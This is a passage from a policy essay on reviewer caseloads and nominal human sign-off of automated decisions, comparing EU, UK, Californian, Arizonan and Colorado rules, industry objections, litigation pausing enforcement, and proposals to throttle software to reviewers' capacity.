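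How strict the presumption should be depends on its consequences. If the only consequence is that the law treats the decision as automated, so that the firm must notify the customer and hear objections, an occasional mistake does little damage. A large fine should require better evidence, especially in an industry where nominal review is rare.

### Leaving it to a court or to the public

If anyone brought the cases to court, judges would probably assess both firms most accurately by treating the pace of review as one factor among several. They could also consider that the credit union's files were renewals and that the insurer's reviewers never opened the documents. Washington's courts treat a public defender's excessive caseload as one such factor when a client appeals.

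But a customer whose $300 claim was refused is unlikely to sue. If one does, the insurer can produce job descriptions to prove its reviewers' authority and certificates to prove their competence, leaving only their pace hard to defend. The customer must then prove how long a proper review takes, probably by paying an expert. A flexible standard that puts the burden of proof on the customer therefore favours large, careless firms in practice, even if they would lose at trial.

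Disclosure costs much less. The credit union would publish a figure of 75 cases a day, with a note about the week when it was 150, and the insurer would publish 750. Some customers might leave the insurer, but people who depend on a benefits office can't choose another one. American nursing homes are now close to this position, with public staffing data but no national minimum. Disclosure is still worth requiring alongside a presumption, because a customer who doesn't know the firm's ratio can't show that it exceeds the threshold.

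### Capacity without a number

The EU has made reviewer capacity a legal duty in one industry. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers companies that organise people's work through software, such as ride-hailing and delivery platforms. Article 10(2) requires them to have "sufficient human resources" to oversee the decisions that automated systems make or support. These reviewers must have the competence, training and authority to override those decisions, and platforms may not punish them for doing so. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account.

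Member states had until December 2, 2026, to put these rules into national law. Article 10(2) differs from all five designs because the duty is to have enough staff, so a labour inspector could find a breach without proving that any particular sign-off was nominal. The directive gives no figure for "sufficient", but it sets minimum rights, so a member state may set its own figure. If a state only copies the phrase, inspectors and courts will have to argue about what "sufficient" means. A platform with three reviewers for a million workers might be the first clear case of insufficient staffing.

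The directive applies to platform work done in the EU, wherever the platform is based. A company therefore can't avoid the staffing duty by employing its reviewers in a cheaper country, as platforms have done with content moderators.

In Britain, the ICO's *Human review*, a page for technical and compliance staff, advises organisations to give reviewers a "manageable caseload" and enough resources to spend appropriate time on their tasks. It lists this among its "ways to meet our expectations". It also tells organisations to log overrides with the reasons for them, and to check that outsourced reviewers do the work as directed. It suggests "mystery shopping" as an option, in which the organisation gives reviewers misleading information to test whether their input is meaningful.

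The advice has less force than a statute and sets no number, so caseload is one factor among several. But data protection law in both the EU and Britain requires an organisation to be able to show that it handles personal data lawfully. A firm that relies on human sign-off and has never counted its reviewers' cases would be in a weak position if a regulator asked for that evidence.

American health insurance laws focus more on who decides. Since January 2025, California has required a physician or another qualified health professional to make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary. An Arizona law in force since July 2026 requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually and exercise independent medical judgment. Neither law sets a minimum review time. California does limit how long an insurer may take to answer a request for treatment, which protects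 patients from delay but gives an understaffed insurer another reason to hurry.

The word "individually" in Arizona's law may prevent batch sign-off better than a minimum review time would. A doctor who approves a thousand denials with one click hasn't reviewed any of them individually, whatever the average time per denial. But if a doctor opens each file briefly, a court would still have to decide whether that was long enough to count as individual review.

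California's privacy rules, which take effect on January 1, 2027, also don't say how long a review must take. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), their test for human involvement requires the reviewer to know how to interpret the machine's output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If the reviewer meets all three conditions, the software falls outside the rules on automated decisions. At 28.8 seconds per case, the insurer's staff would probably fail the analysis condition, but a regulator would have to argue this from general principles.

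### Colorado presumes that the machine mattered

Colorado has gone further with its Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, signed in May 2026. The Act applies when the technology's output "materially influences" a decision about, for example, someone's job, housing, loan, insurance or health care. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. Employers and other users of the technology have an interest in saying that a person made the decision and the software barely mattered.

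Colorado's attorney general adopted rules on November 19, which Staney (2026) quotes in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*. Under Rule 6.2, Colorado presumes material influence if the software produced a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the employer reviewed that output "before or during the decision-making process". This presumption applies regardless of the reviewer's caseload.

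An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person who decided independently reviewed substantial information other than the software's output, and had the authority and expertise to do so. It can also show that the person "had the time reasonably necessary", or that the decision went against the software. In the rules' example, a hiring manager interviews candidates, looks at their work samples and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else can't rebut the presumption.

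Time was added to the standard late. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two versions in August, and neither listed time. One version would have accepted proof that the decision-maker recorded an independent judgment before seeing the output. In the heart-sound trial, working in that order did not protect doctors from bad advice.

Under the presumption, the employer has to account for the capacity ratio in its own case. If a recruiter had three hours for 120 applicants, or 90 seconds each, an employer that says the recruiter studied everyone's work samples would have to explain how that was possible. The attorney general doesn't have to prove how long the task takes, so uncertainty about the minimum time, which usually protects the employer, now counts against it. An employer with no record of recruiters' hours may be unable to rebut the presumption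 even if the review was careful.

The presumption concerns only whether the law applies, not whether the review was nominal or the employer discriminated. An employer that fails to rebut it must give notice and, after a rejection, explain the software's role within 30 days. If the applicant asks for a human review, the employer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45. The credit union could accept these duties instead of contesting the presumption. But small firms have the same duties, because Colorado exempts no firm for being small, as Zweifel-Keegan notes, whereas California's rules cover mainly businesses with about $28 million in revenue or data on 100,000 people.

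AI "may not assist" in the human review that follows a request. This ban removes the risk that the reviewer will defer to a second machine, but it may also make reviews slower and less accurate. In a study by Worledge and colleagues, law students checked default judgments more quickly and accurately with an AI assistant. The statute also requires the review only where it is "commercially reasonable". Under the August draft, Colorado would have presumed a review reasonable after a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*.

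Applicants may learn little of use about the original reviewer. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* required a rejection notice to describe the role of any human reviewer. Its sample notice for a scholarship includes the statement that "a human reviewer verified the outcome of the decision". A university could send that statement after a four-second review. Adding the reviewer's caseload for that day would give the student some reason to believe or doubt it.

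### The objections and the pause in enforcement

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, objected to an October draft under which the presumption applied only if the output was also "consistent with the outcome". Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, wrote for the Chamber that this "penalizes accuracy", because the presumption would also apply to a trained reviewer who independently reaches the same answer as the software.

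The statistical point is sound. Suppose the software and an independent reviewer are each right 95% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree in 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 90%, of cases. A reviewer who copies the software agrees in all of them, so agreement in a single case is almost no help in telling the two kinds of reviewer apart. The adopted rule, as Staney quotes it, no longer requires agreement. The presumption therefore seems to cover even more decisions, which is unlikely to please the Chamber. The presumption is easier to defend as a way of making the party with the records produce them than as an estimate of what probably happened.

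Crenshaw also objected that the draft's rule on human review was too prescriptive, since the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. This may be the right reading of the statute, but training and authority are not enough to show that review is genuine. The advisers in Poland's employment offices had the authority to override the algorithm but too little time to exercise that authority.

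The complaint about timing is stronger. The Chamber wanted at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations, and Colorado left six weeks. The state said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw pointed out that such a statement doesn't bind it. He also criticised the state for publishing no estimate of what the rules would cost businesses. The privacy group EPIC and two consumer and children's organisations instead urged Colorado to strengthen the rules.

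Nobody can enforce these requirements yet. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Only the attorney general may bring a case, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had already sued over the 2024 law, and in April 2026 a magistrate judge suspended enforcement until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. Violations before that date cannot be investigated or penalized, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

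The order also covers the law's replacement. The law firm Proskauer quotes it as giving xAI 28 days after the "final adoption" of rules to file its request. If that period started on November 19, it ends on December 17. But Staney describes the rules as adopted but not yet final, so the deadline may be later. Until the court decides, an employer in Colorado could rely on nominal sign-off without risking a penalty under this law.

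### Slowing the machine to the reviewers' pace

All these rules apply only after a review has happened. Two proposals from 2026 would instead stop cases from reaching reviewers who have no time for them. Reid and colleagues would slow or pause the system when reviewers exceed their maximum load, and Naito would let unfinished work wait once the review hours run out.

Either could become a legal duty. At four minutes per case, the insurer's twelve reviewers can handle 1,080 decisions a day, so its software would have to stop at that number. With 9,000 claims arriving each day, the queue would grow by 7,920 a day and pass 79,000 within two working weeks. The insurer would have to hire people, openly automate some decisions or explain the delays to its customers. It could no longer hide a shortage of reviewers by shortening each review.

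Who suffers from the delay depends on who started the process. Under Robodebt, the government started it by sending people demands for money, so holding the notices until an employee had checked them would have delayed the government somewhat and harmed the recipients very little. But waiting can harm a benefits claimant who needs the money for rent. Limiting reviewers' caseloads could leave claimants waiting, just as limiting lawyers' caseloads left defendants waiting in Oregon.

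Restricting the number of cases that enter the queue raises a similar problem. A patent office could limit how many applications each company files, but a benefits office can't tell people in need to apply next month. It would be better to limit what the software may send to reviewers, for instance by letting it flag only as many suspected overpayments as staff can investigate. Some decisions are also urgent because both delaying action and leaving a mistake uncorrected can cause harm. A ride-hailing platform that suspects a driver of assault shouldn't have to wait for a free reviewer before acting. It could suspend the account provisionally and guarantee a review within a day or two.

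### Cost, difficulty and false reassurance

The cost of extra reviewers can look large as a total but small per decision. If each costs the insurer $60,000 a year, 88 more would cost about $5.3 million, or $2.35 for each of the 2.25 million decisions it makes in 250 working days. An extra $2.35 is little when the decision is to refuse an operation, but it is a lot for a disputed $10 refund. Supporters of a limit can add that a firm avoids the expense if it admits that the decisions are automated and provides the safeguards. This argument fails where the law requires a person's involvement, as with health insurance denials in Arizona.

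A more serious objection to a single number is that cases differ. A fixed cap needs case weights to be fair, and someone has to measure them, update them and stop firms from choosing their own. A national regulator might manage this for insurance claims but not for every kind of decision that software now makes. A presumption with a very high threshold needs much less precision. If a reviewer had 28.8 seconds for a claim, it doesn't matter whether the claim deserved three minutes or six, although the regulator must still know roughly how fast an expert can handle the easiest claims.

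The objection that a ratio gives false reassurance applies to human oversight in general. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 policies that prescribe such oversight and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. The policies therefore legitimise flawed and controversial systems, because an agency can cite its human reviewers instead of fixing the system's faults. They also let the agency blame frontline staff for bad decisions.

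Much of the evidence on automation bias supports Green's first claim, and an agency could use a good ratio to deflect criticism of its oversight. A safe harbour is the most open to this objection because it would also give legal protection to firms with a good ratio. A presumption that sign-off is not genuine when caseloads exceed a threshold is less open to it, provided that firms gain no legal benefit from staying below the threshold.

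Green would also require proof much earlier. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it publicly and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public would have a chance to approve or reject the plan. Testing reviewers with seeded cases at the intended caseload for a full working day could provide some of that evidence. This would be expensive for the credit union, unless its software supplier ran the tests for many small lenders at once. A benefits office with 3,000 recommendations a day and two reviewers would need about a day for the test, and would learn the result before it refused anyone.
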